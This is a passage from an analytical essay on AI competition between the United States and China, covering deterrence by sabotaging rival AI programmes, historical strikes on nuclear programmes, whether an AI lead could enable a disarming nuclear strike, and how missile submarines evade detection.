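The first premise requires Chinese leaders to understand what is happening in American laboratories and what it will lead to. Delaney expects them to know fairly well what is happening, because Chinese intelligence is capable and American AI companies are not secure enough to keep it out. Predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. Influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so if the models can, China might realise it too late.

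Delaney thinks the decisive advances will probably take months or years, which is fast enough for the United States to pull ahead but slow enough for China to react. The theory of deterrence depends on the pace falling within this fairly narrow range.

Even a well-informed government would have trouble choosing when to act, because no single step makes an AI programme intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is a definite event. The red line most often proposed is the automation of AI research, but AI already does part of that work at the leading companies, and its share has grown gradually. The United States could also keep adding computing power in increments too small to seem worth a war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be neither a distinct nor an observable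 event.

Delaney replies that vague thresholds can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow the race. It is less reassuring about the risk of war, because a government that does not know where the threshold is may cross it while believing that it is still far from doing so.

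Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically give a state dominance. The state would have to find uses for it that were worth the cost, and it might fail to do so. Chinese leaders might well share this view, and if they did, they would have much less reason to attack. According to Stokes, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it guides Silicon Valley's.

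### Whether China would attack

If China expected to be disempowered, it would have a strong motive to attack. Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its core interests, and that the commitment problem makes an American promise of restraint hard to believe. The United States could try to make its promise more credible by training its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to prevent anyone from making a version that would. But it might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to verify that the models had been trained this way.

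The danger might also be smaller than it looked. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which the United States would be almost certain to win any confrontation, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it could win while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might still lose some of its cities in a confrontation, or be distracted from an economic boom that it would rather enjoy in peace.

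Norms are another obstacle to an attack. States often hack one another, but a missile strike on a rival great power's civilian AI project would break with every existing norm. Such norms can change within a generation, and Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. A war over Taiwan could change them much faster, because once the two countries were firing at each other, attacking data centres too would seem a small step.

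### Whether the United States would hold back

Delaney argues for restraint by pointing to what each side could lose. American voters do not particularly want their country to dominate the world through AI, and they very much want to avoid a nuclear war. The United States could also get most of what it wants while China remains a great power, so a bargain should be possible. It would be easier to reach if China offered to slow down too. If China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own, Washington would probably see this as an attempt to win the race by force and respond accordingly.

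But giving in to sabotage would look weak, and officials who favoured a tougher line might prevail even if a deal were in the national interest. The United States might also think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney believes a gradual campaign would address this, because small attacks would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

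The victim may misread even the first small attack on its AI programme. Defenders who discover an intruder in a laboratory's network often cannot tell whether the intruder wants to copy a model or damage it, and they may not know who sent the intruder. In one of their crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues simulated a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants' preferred responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were incompatible. A government that blamed the wrong attacker could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

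Suppose the United States correctly blames China for corrupting a training run and responds by disabling a Chinese data centre. The original attack has gained China perhaps a few weeks. The Americans are now alert and have made another cyberattack harder, and China must either accept American superintelligence or try something more destructive. If it turns to physical sabotage, the effects may spread further than it planned. Commercial data centres may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as AI developers, and Delaney warns that the victim may see an attack on these centres as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

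A missile strike on the American mainland would be more dangerous still. China's main intercontinental missiles, such as the DF-41, are nuclear weapons. American officers who detected one launched from China could not know whether its target was a data centre or whether its warhead was conventional, and they would have perhaps half an hour to advise the president. The United States could reach Chinese data centres with conventional bombs and cruise missiles, but it might first have to attack air defences and command posts on the Chinese mainland, some of which could also protect China's nuclear forces. In either case, the country under attack would have good reason to fear that the attacker meant to destroy more than a data centre.

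### When a limited attack is worth the risk

The model in the previous section treated war as something that settles a dispute for good. An attack on an AI programme usually buys only time, so it needs a different test. A limited attack is worthwhile for the attacker when

s × V > k + r × W

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of the delay, k is the direct loss from the attack, r is the added risk that the attack leads to a major war, and W is the loss from that war. V, k and W are fractions or multiples of everything at stake in the rivalry.

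Suppose an attack has an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the delay it would cause is worth a tenth of the stakes (V = 0.1), the direct cost is a hundredth of the stakes (k = 0.01), and a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing everything at stake (W = 10). The expected benefit is 0.05, or 0.04 after subtracting the direct cost. Dividing 0.04 by 10 gives 0.004, so the attack is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.4% chance of war. The attacker in the previous section could tolerate a 2% chance because it hoped to remove the threat permanently.

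| Change to the example | Highest tolerable risk of war |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Success is certain (s = 1) | 0.9% |
| The delay is worth half as much (V = 0.05) | 0.15% |
| The delay is worth half of everything at stake (V = 0.5) | 2.4% |
| War would cost no more than the stakes themselves (W = 1) | 4% |
| War would be a hundred times as bad as losing the stakes (W = 100) | 0.04% |

The risk r is the product of three chances: that the victim identifies the attacker, that it then retaliates by force, and that the retaliation leads to a major war. After a missile strike, the victim would almost certainly identify the attacker. If the other two chances are 50% and 5%, r is 2.5%, about six times the limit. For a cyberattack the three chances might be 50%, 10% and 1%, which makes r 0.05%. An almost free cyberattack with a 50% chance of causing a delay worth only 2% of the stakes would be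 worth a risk of up to 0.1%, twice that figure. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a government that would never bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres might still be tempted to hack them.

The risk an attacker will accept can change as the race goes on. A delay that is worth a tenth of the stakes today might be worth half of them when the rival seems weeks away from superintelligence, and the attacker would then accept six times the risk. A government that began with cyberattacks for sound reasons could therefore come to decide that bombing is justified.

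The delay an attack causes is also temporary, so the attacker may have to strike again. If the victim rebuilds each time and the attacker strikes ten times, with a 0.4% risk of war each time, the chance that at least one strike leads to war is about 4%. But the test counts only the risk that the attack adds, which may be small if the two sides are already fighting.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

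The closest precedents are cases where governments attacked, or considered attacking, a rival's nuclear programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration began studying how to keep China from getting the bomb, including by air strikes. That July, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in helping. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The doubts about intelligence proved sound, since the bomb used uranium and American analysts had expected plutonium.

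By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting the Soviet Union on their border. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Americans made their disapproval known, and no attack came. Moscow may only have wanted to frighten China into negotiating, and the two governments did open border talks in October. But even if the threat was a bluff, it brought the two nuclear powers closer to war. Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their forces on alert, including their few nuclear missiles.

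Attackers have been bolder against countries without nuclear weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not hit back. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb, so the attack may have made the problem worse.

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The case supports the idea that covert sabotage can avoid a war but may not achieve much.

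On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, after giving notice, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the attacks delayed the programme by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. International inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks did not settle the conflict, and the United States began a new round of strikes on Iran in February 2026.

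In a 2010 study of the years 1941 to 2000, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. For the United States, China meets all three conditions. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so their results reveal little about how strongly an existing arsenal protects its owner.

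There are few cases to judge from, but the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 suggests that nuclear weapons give a state considerable protection from attack. That protection is weaker once a war has begun. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in February 1991, during the Gulf War, although Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. Ukrainian drones hit Russian strategic bombers in 2025. Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation, but neither had much to do with preventing a future shift in power.

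The comparison with AI is imperfect. Unlike a missile base, a data centre is not part of a state's deterrent, so its owner might react more calmly to losing it. On the other hand, most countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked could not have destroyed the attacker.

### Strikes on data centres in 2026

In early March 2026, soon after the war between the United States and Iran began, drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the US military as their reason.

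Amazon's description of the damage suggests how vulnerable such buildings are. The drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In July Iran claimed a second, heavier attack. Its forces said they had used cruise missiles to destroy what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

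Six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon runs separately so that a failure in one zone does not stop the others. Amazon's Bahrain operation was effectively offline. But Haranas reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An attacker trying to stop an AI programme would face the same difficulty, since the work could resume elsewhere, though a large training run, which may need tens of thousands of chips in one place, would be harder to move than an ordinary company's records.

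The Gulf strikes were not preventive attacks on an AI programme. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had relatively little further escalation to fear, and it hit American property in the Gulf rather than on American soil. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether China would bomb an American laboratory in peacetime, though they do make data centres harder to dismiss as targets. As an intermediate step, a rival could attack the large AI data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf, which it might consider less provocative than attacking one in Texas.

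### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

Most writing on MAIM is about a possible Chinese attack on an American programme. Stokes, who served in the Obama White House, considers the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States should do if China develops it first. His recommendations include a government exercise on whether to block a Chinese AGI project, at what point and by what means, preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and setting up diplomatic channels with China on AI.

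Press coverage concentrated on the most extreme option, bombing. The *South China Morning Post* published a story that The Star in Malaysia reprinted as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Stokes also warns that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

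As early as 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, though to enforce an international ban on advanced AI rather than to win a race. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the *South China Morning Post* that striking Chinese data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

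Stokes's view of AGI is a good argument against using the option, because bombing makes sense only to someone who expects far more from AGI. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, as Stokes believes, delaying China's programme is worth less, and by the test above even a small risk of war would rule out a strike.

Planning a strike is much less dangerous than carrying one out, and an exercise might well persuade officials that a strike is a bad option, but the preparations could still cause trouble. At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Some of it would probably have to come from inside the networks of Chinese AI companies. If China discovered the intruders, it could not reliably tell whether they were measuring its progress or preparing an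 attack.

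## Whether a lead in AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The strength of the motive for a preventive attack depends on what a rival could do with its AI. In the worked example of a declining state, attacking looked better than waiting because the state would have nothing once its rival had pulled ahead. But a state that could still destroy its rival's cities would keep something, since the rival could hardly invade it or overthrow its government. If its nuclear weapons guaranteed it a third of what was at stake, waiting would be worth about 0.4, twice the 0.2 it could expect from war. Even a guarantee of 11% would make waiting as good as fighting.

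Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, drew a similar conclusion in a March 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They argue that while deterrence lasts, one nuclear power will not be able to use AI to dominate another, however rich or well armed it becomes. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles its rival fired back.

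### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon says he thinks AGI would not give a country a reliable way to cancel nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so its safety does not depend on its size or wealth. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI had made enormously rich would face other nuclear powers much as the United States faces North Korea today.

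A disarming strike would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse it. Air traffic control is also complicated, but its operators learn from every flight. If a strike had to destroy 300 silos and mobile launchers, with a 99% chance of success against each, it would destroy all of them only about 5% of the time. With a 99.9% chance against each, it would do so about 74% of the time. The attacker's leaders would not know which estimate to believe, since both would come from simulations built on guesses about the enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

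Fearon also argues that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to send a missile launcher, even a superintelligence cannot know the result before the order goes out. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Even if a perfect intelligence found the best available gamble, it would still lose a significant part of the time.

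The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, cut its command computers off from outside networks, or deliver its bombs in some other way. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. A desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Fearon reports a suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal if they became easy to detect in the oceans.

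He concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry by then. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces. He thinks a premeditated attempt would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

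### Is a perfect picture impossible to compute?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than Fearon, arguing that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to combine sensor data into the complete picture that a disarming strike needs. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, explains his two reasons.

The simpler reason is that some of the data will be false. Sensors make mistakes and enemies plant evidence. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and can't get that theory from the data because the data may be part of the deception.

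Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If two satellites each detect 20 trucks, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match one list of detections to the other. A computer can still find the best match quickly with standard methods. With three or more lists, however, no known method is fast in every case, and five lists allow more than 10⁷³ combinations. Extra sensors help rule out false interpretations of the data, but they can also increase the work faster than anyone can add computing power.

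Lin points out that this result applies only to the worst case, and that the situations commanders actually meet may be much easier. A nearly correct answer can also take far less computing than a perfect one. If a satellite network tracks a truck continuously after it leaves its garrison, there are far fewer detections to match.

The argument is stronger when the defender is trying to create the worst case. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest that the technique behind deepfakes could produce false sensor signals that look like real military targets. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test a deception on them before using it. A nearly correct answer is also of limited use to an attacker, since one missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Geist therefore gives an attacker good reason to doubt any computed picture of a rival's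 forces, but he does not show that a disarming strike is impossible.

### The case that cost was the real obstacle

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been prohibitively expensive but was never physically impossible. The attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

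1. Prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires its missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands.
2. Find the enemy's missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.
4. Destroy every missile silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive.
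6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use weapons that could kill millions of people.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against missile defence. Suppose AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. The defender then spends ten cents to cancel each dollar, and the country with better AI can afford to stop every missile its rival adds.

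Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because much aerospace work is done at desks. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research, development and administration account for roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the remaining costs, which include materials, parts and technicians' wages, would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold fall is therefore conceivable but looks optimistic.

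The ratio also changes much less if the rival's costs fall too. Pimpale's longer survey, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. With so short a lead, China would have the same cheap engineering long before the United States had finished building anything on this scale. The argument works only if the lead is much longer, which could happen if AI began to speed up AI research in one country but not the other.

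### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos do not move, so destroying them depends mainly on accuracy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2006 that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy Russia's nuclear forces on land, far more than it has deployed today. A 1986 study estimated that fallout alone from an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2 and 15 million people.

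AI could plausibly make missiles more accurate, because guidance depends heavily on software. More accurate missiles would need fewer and smaller warheads. According to Pimpale, a warhead that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo could destroy it with a 5-kiloton explosion, and one that typically lands within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. An attack with such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for a leader to consider.

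Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and send them out in a crisis. In a surprise attack, most of them would be at known locations. Once they disperse, an attacker could follow them with radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a suitable network in 2028. AI could search the images much faster than human analysts. The attacker would not need an exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Simply making launchers faster would therefore help the defender, because on open ground, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since the last sighting.

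Pimpale considers mobile launchers easier to find than submarines, but hiding them is also cheap. A tunnel of fine metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. The attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, and the defender could then seal the tunnels or fill them with decoy trucks. Each round costs the defender money and takes away some of the freedom of movement that made mobile launchers attractive. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned that states could respond by building more nuclear weapons.

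### Warning and command systems

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine near the enemy's coast could hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes by firing on a low, flat path. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to make sense of the warning and respond. Pimpale regards launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, as the easiest obstacle to overcome and the one where AI is needed least, since most of the weapons needed already exist.

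AI could make more difference to cyberattacks on the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. The US networks comprise more than 150 systems, and some of their software almost certainly has flaws. Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. But Stuxnet crossed one to reach Iran's centrifuges, so an air gap doesn't guarantee protection. A bigger problem for the attacker is that it cannot test its software on the real network. If the victim noticed a test, it might think a nuclear attack had begun.

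A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. Pimpale thinks an attacker could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but would struggle to cut off silos if their owner had buried enough spare cables. Killing the country's leaders might delay retaliation by another ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, and would leave nobody able to surrender. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that Britain has been destroyed.

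### Missile defence

The better an attacker's missile defence, the more failures it can make up for in the rest of the attack. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at every warhead raises the chance of stopping it to about 96%, if the interceptors' failures are independent. But the 44 would then be enough for only 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all, and one surviving submarine could launch several dozen.

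Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they can release their warheads and decoys. The estimated cost is about $20 billion, split equally between launches and hardware. This assumes that the price of reaching orbit falls from $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that each interceptor costs $100,000. The system would cost between $250 billion and $310 billion at the current launch price and with interceptors as expensive as those in a similar American plan of the 1980s. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system under discussion in the United States that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

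Even if interceptors were cheap, only a few would be close enough to stop a missile at any moment, because satellites in low orbit are always moving. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile the enemy could fire in quick succession from the same place. Even at Pimpale's prices, that is $2 billion for every additional missile. A $100 million missile would be 20 times cheaper, so the cost-exchange ratio would strongly favour the retaliating side. The advantage would be smaller for missiles launched far apart, because the same network could intercept several of them.

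### What rests on physics, cost and time

Some obstacles to a disarming strike are physical, and more capable AI would not change them. Seawater blocks radar, interceptors in low orbit cannot hover over a submarine, and missiles take time to arrive. Geist's argument about computing is mathematical, and it is as firm as these physical limits only in the hardest cases.

The number of satellites and interceptors an attacker can build depends largely on cost, and Pimpale is right that AI could change what is possible there. But cheaper hardware would not resolve Fearon's point about testing. An attacker could buy twice as many interceptors to allow for failures, but if none of them could distinguish a new decoy from a warhead, the extra ones would fail too.

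Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the defender would have time to respond. Pimpale's survey gives rough estimates for both sides, assuming that the attacker has much better AI:

| Step | Who would take it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Build mesh and cloth tunnels for mobile launchers | Defender | Weeks to months |
| Put new surveillance satellites into orbit | Attacker | At least one or two years |
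| Make submarines findable | Attacker | Two to four years |
| Build missile defences against a weakened retaliation | Attacker | Three to five years |
| Build new submarines | Defender | Five to seven years at best |

On land, the defender can adapt faster than the attacker can build. At sea, the defender could not replace its submarines in time and would have to rely on quicker measures, such as using decoys and changing where they patrol.

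The attacker could gain time through secrecy, perhaps by disguising radar satellites as a communications network. But Pimpale's plan depends on missile defence, because some weapons would probably survive the strike, and nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors. A rival that saw them going up would have years to add missiles or find other ways to deliver its bombs. It might also try to sabotage the leading country's AI programme. Pimpale warns that sabotage would work only before the lead became overwhelming, so a rival government that accepted this would have a reason to attack soon.

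A sudden leap in AI would leave countries less time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that it could change her conclusion. AI is already ahead of the survey's timetable. Pimpale expected models to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but in November 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days. Factories and launch sites are harder to speed up, and Pimpale names mass production as the largest technical uncertainty. Fearon's conclusion therefore looks sound for a country that has several kinds of nuclear forces and responds promptly to new threats, but it is less certain for one that has a small arsenal or notices the danger late.

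### Why submarines are the hardest part

In a surprise attack, the attacker would already know where the silos, airfields, garrisons and naval bases were, and would mainly have to find the weapons on submarines at sea. Mobile launchers can also hide in a crisis, but they stay inside their owner's territory and mostly on roads, where satellites can look for them. American missile submarines can hide in the open ocean, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater.

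New sensors and better data analysis may expose submarines as well as mobile missiles, as the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). But if a single submarine escaped, the attacker could lose dozens of cities, even after destroying every silo, launcher and bomber on land. An American submarine on patrol carries about 80 warheads on average and can fire its missiles about a minute apart from one place, which is the kind of attack that interceptors in orbit are least able to stop.

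## How missile submarines hide and how they are searched for

A missile submarine is a steel vessel about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, and it disturbs the water whenever it moves. It can hide because most of these disturbances fade within a short distance. Sound, however, can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres underwater and sometimes thousands (Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues, *Climate Change and Military Power*, 2024). Sensors that detect other traces, such as a submarine's magnetic field or its wake, have so far had too short a range or given too many false alarms to search an ocean. A missile submarine's safety therefore depends largely on how far away another vessel can detect its sound.

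### Making a submarine quiet

The reactor in a nuclear submarine makes steam to drive turbines. The turbines, gears and pumps vibrate, the hull passes the vibration into the water, and the propeller adds its own noise. Designers reduce the noise by isolating the machinery from the hull, giving the propeller more blades with a more complicated shape, or putting it inside a duct. Stefanick notes that skilled technicians have to maintain all of this.

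The captain can also make the boat quieter by slowing down. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific and is about 250 kilometres wide. An array of underwater microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. A much larger array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90 kilometres.

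Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 20 dB means a hundred times. Underwater decibels use a different reference level from decibels in air, so a 110 dB submarine is much quieter than a 110 dB rock concert. Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s radiated 150 to 170 dB, and American ones in the 2010s about 95 dB, according to public estimates quoted by Gilli and colleagues, who warn that they may be inaccurate. If these figures are right, the American submarines radiated less than a 300,000th as much sound power.

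The same estimates put recent Russian submarines at about 110 dB and Chinese ones at 110 to 120 dB. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese submarines were too quiet for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

### How the sea bends and masks sound

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, and a little faster where the water is warmer or the pressure is higher. The speed varies by only a few per cent, but this is enough to bend a sound wave towards the water where it travels more slowly.

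Wind and waves mix the water near the surface, which keeps its temperature fairly even. Sound there often bends gently upwards and stays in this top layer, called a surface duct. Below the layer, the water gets colder quickly and sound bends down. Little sound from near the surface can reach the area between these two paths, called a shadow zone. The sonar on a warship's hull may therefore miss a submarine in the shadow zone, even one quite close to the ship.

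Much deeper, the temperature hardly changes, but the pressure keeps rising, so the sound speeds up and bends back towards the surface. It reaches the surface in rings around the source called convergence zones. In a simulation of the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay, Gilli and colleagues found that a submarine near the surface could be easiest to hear from 60 to 80 kilometres away and from about 140 to 150 kilometres away. A ship could therefore hear a submarine 70 kilometres away but miss one 30 kilometres away. Low-frequency sound can also travel thousands of kilometres in a deep channel where its speed is lowest.

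The paths that sound takes through the sea can change within a day. On a sunny afternoon, the surface water warms and bends sound from a ship's sonar downwards, so the ship may no longer detect a fairly shallow submarine that it could have detected in the morning.

Sound is harder to predict in shallow seas because it keeps hitting the bottom, and sand, mud and rock reflect different amounts of it. Stefanick cites measurements off Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines, in which a small change in direction altered the loss of sound by 20 to 30 dB.

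A submarine's sound also has to stand out from the noise of ships, waves, rain and animals. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, this background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions, it has recently been rising by about 10 dB a decade as shipping increases. Stefanick points out that such differences in local conditions can reduce detection ranges more than decades of work on making submarines quieter.

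### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar detects the sound a submarine makes and sends out no signal itself, so the submarine gets no warning. It works best at low frequencies, because low-frequency sound weakens less as it travels. The United States began laying a network of passive sensors on the seabed in the 1950s, and the Navy eventually learned to tell individual Soviet submarines apart by their sound.

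A passive sensor usually gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To locate a submarine, the searcher has to take several bearings from different positions while the target is also moving. During the Cold War, American attack submarines could do this because they were quieter than the Soviet boats they followed and could manoeuvre faster without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

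Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. It can find a submarine that makes no noise, and navies have come to depend on it more as submarines have become quieter. Its great disadvantage is that the pulse reveals the searcher. The pulse travels only one way to reach the submarine, while the searcher must detect a much weaker echo that has also travelled back. The submarine can therefore usually detect the sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and turn away before it is found. Many submarines also have rubbery coatings that absorb part of the pulse.

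Buff's *So What If the Seas Were Transparent?* gives a simple rule for sound that spreads evenly in all directions. The sound a submarine makes weakens with the square of the distance, but an echo weakens with the fourth power, because the sound spreads out on the way to the submarine and again on the way back. Doubling the range of a passive sonar therefore requires detecting a signal a quarter as strong, while doubling the range of an active sonar requires sending a pulse 16 times as powerful or detecting an echo a sixteenth as strong. Stefanick reports that one type of active sonar has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the Yellow Sea, which is nowhere deeper than 140 metres. The range depends on the season and the depth of the equipment, and longer ranges are possible.

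### The collision of HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant

On the night of 3 to 4 February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided underwater in the Atlantic. Each could carry 16 nuclear missiles. The crews did not know what they had hit, according to AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009). On 6 February the French defence ministry announced that its submarine, Le Triomphant, had struck a submerged object, "probably a container", according to The Irish Times' *British and French nuclear subs collide in Atlantic*. Nobody was hurt, and both submarines returned to port under their own power. The Independent reported that the impact had destroyed the French submarine's sonar dome, which holds equipment for detecting other submarines.

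The French defence minister, Hervé Morin, explained the collision by saying that such submarines "make less noise than a shrimp". Both were moving very slowly and were probably using only passive sonar, since an active pulse would have revealed their positions. Rough weather would have added to the background noise. Two of the world's most advanced submarines apparently could not hear each other from far enough away to avoid colliding.

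Neither boat was hunting the other, and an attack submarine towing a long sonar array might have been better at detecting one. But the case is useful because navies keep their real detection ranges secret, and this one became public only because of an accident.

### The sonar equation

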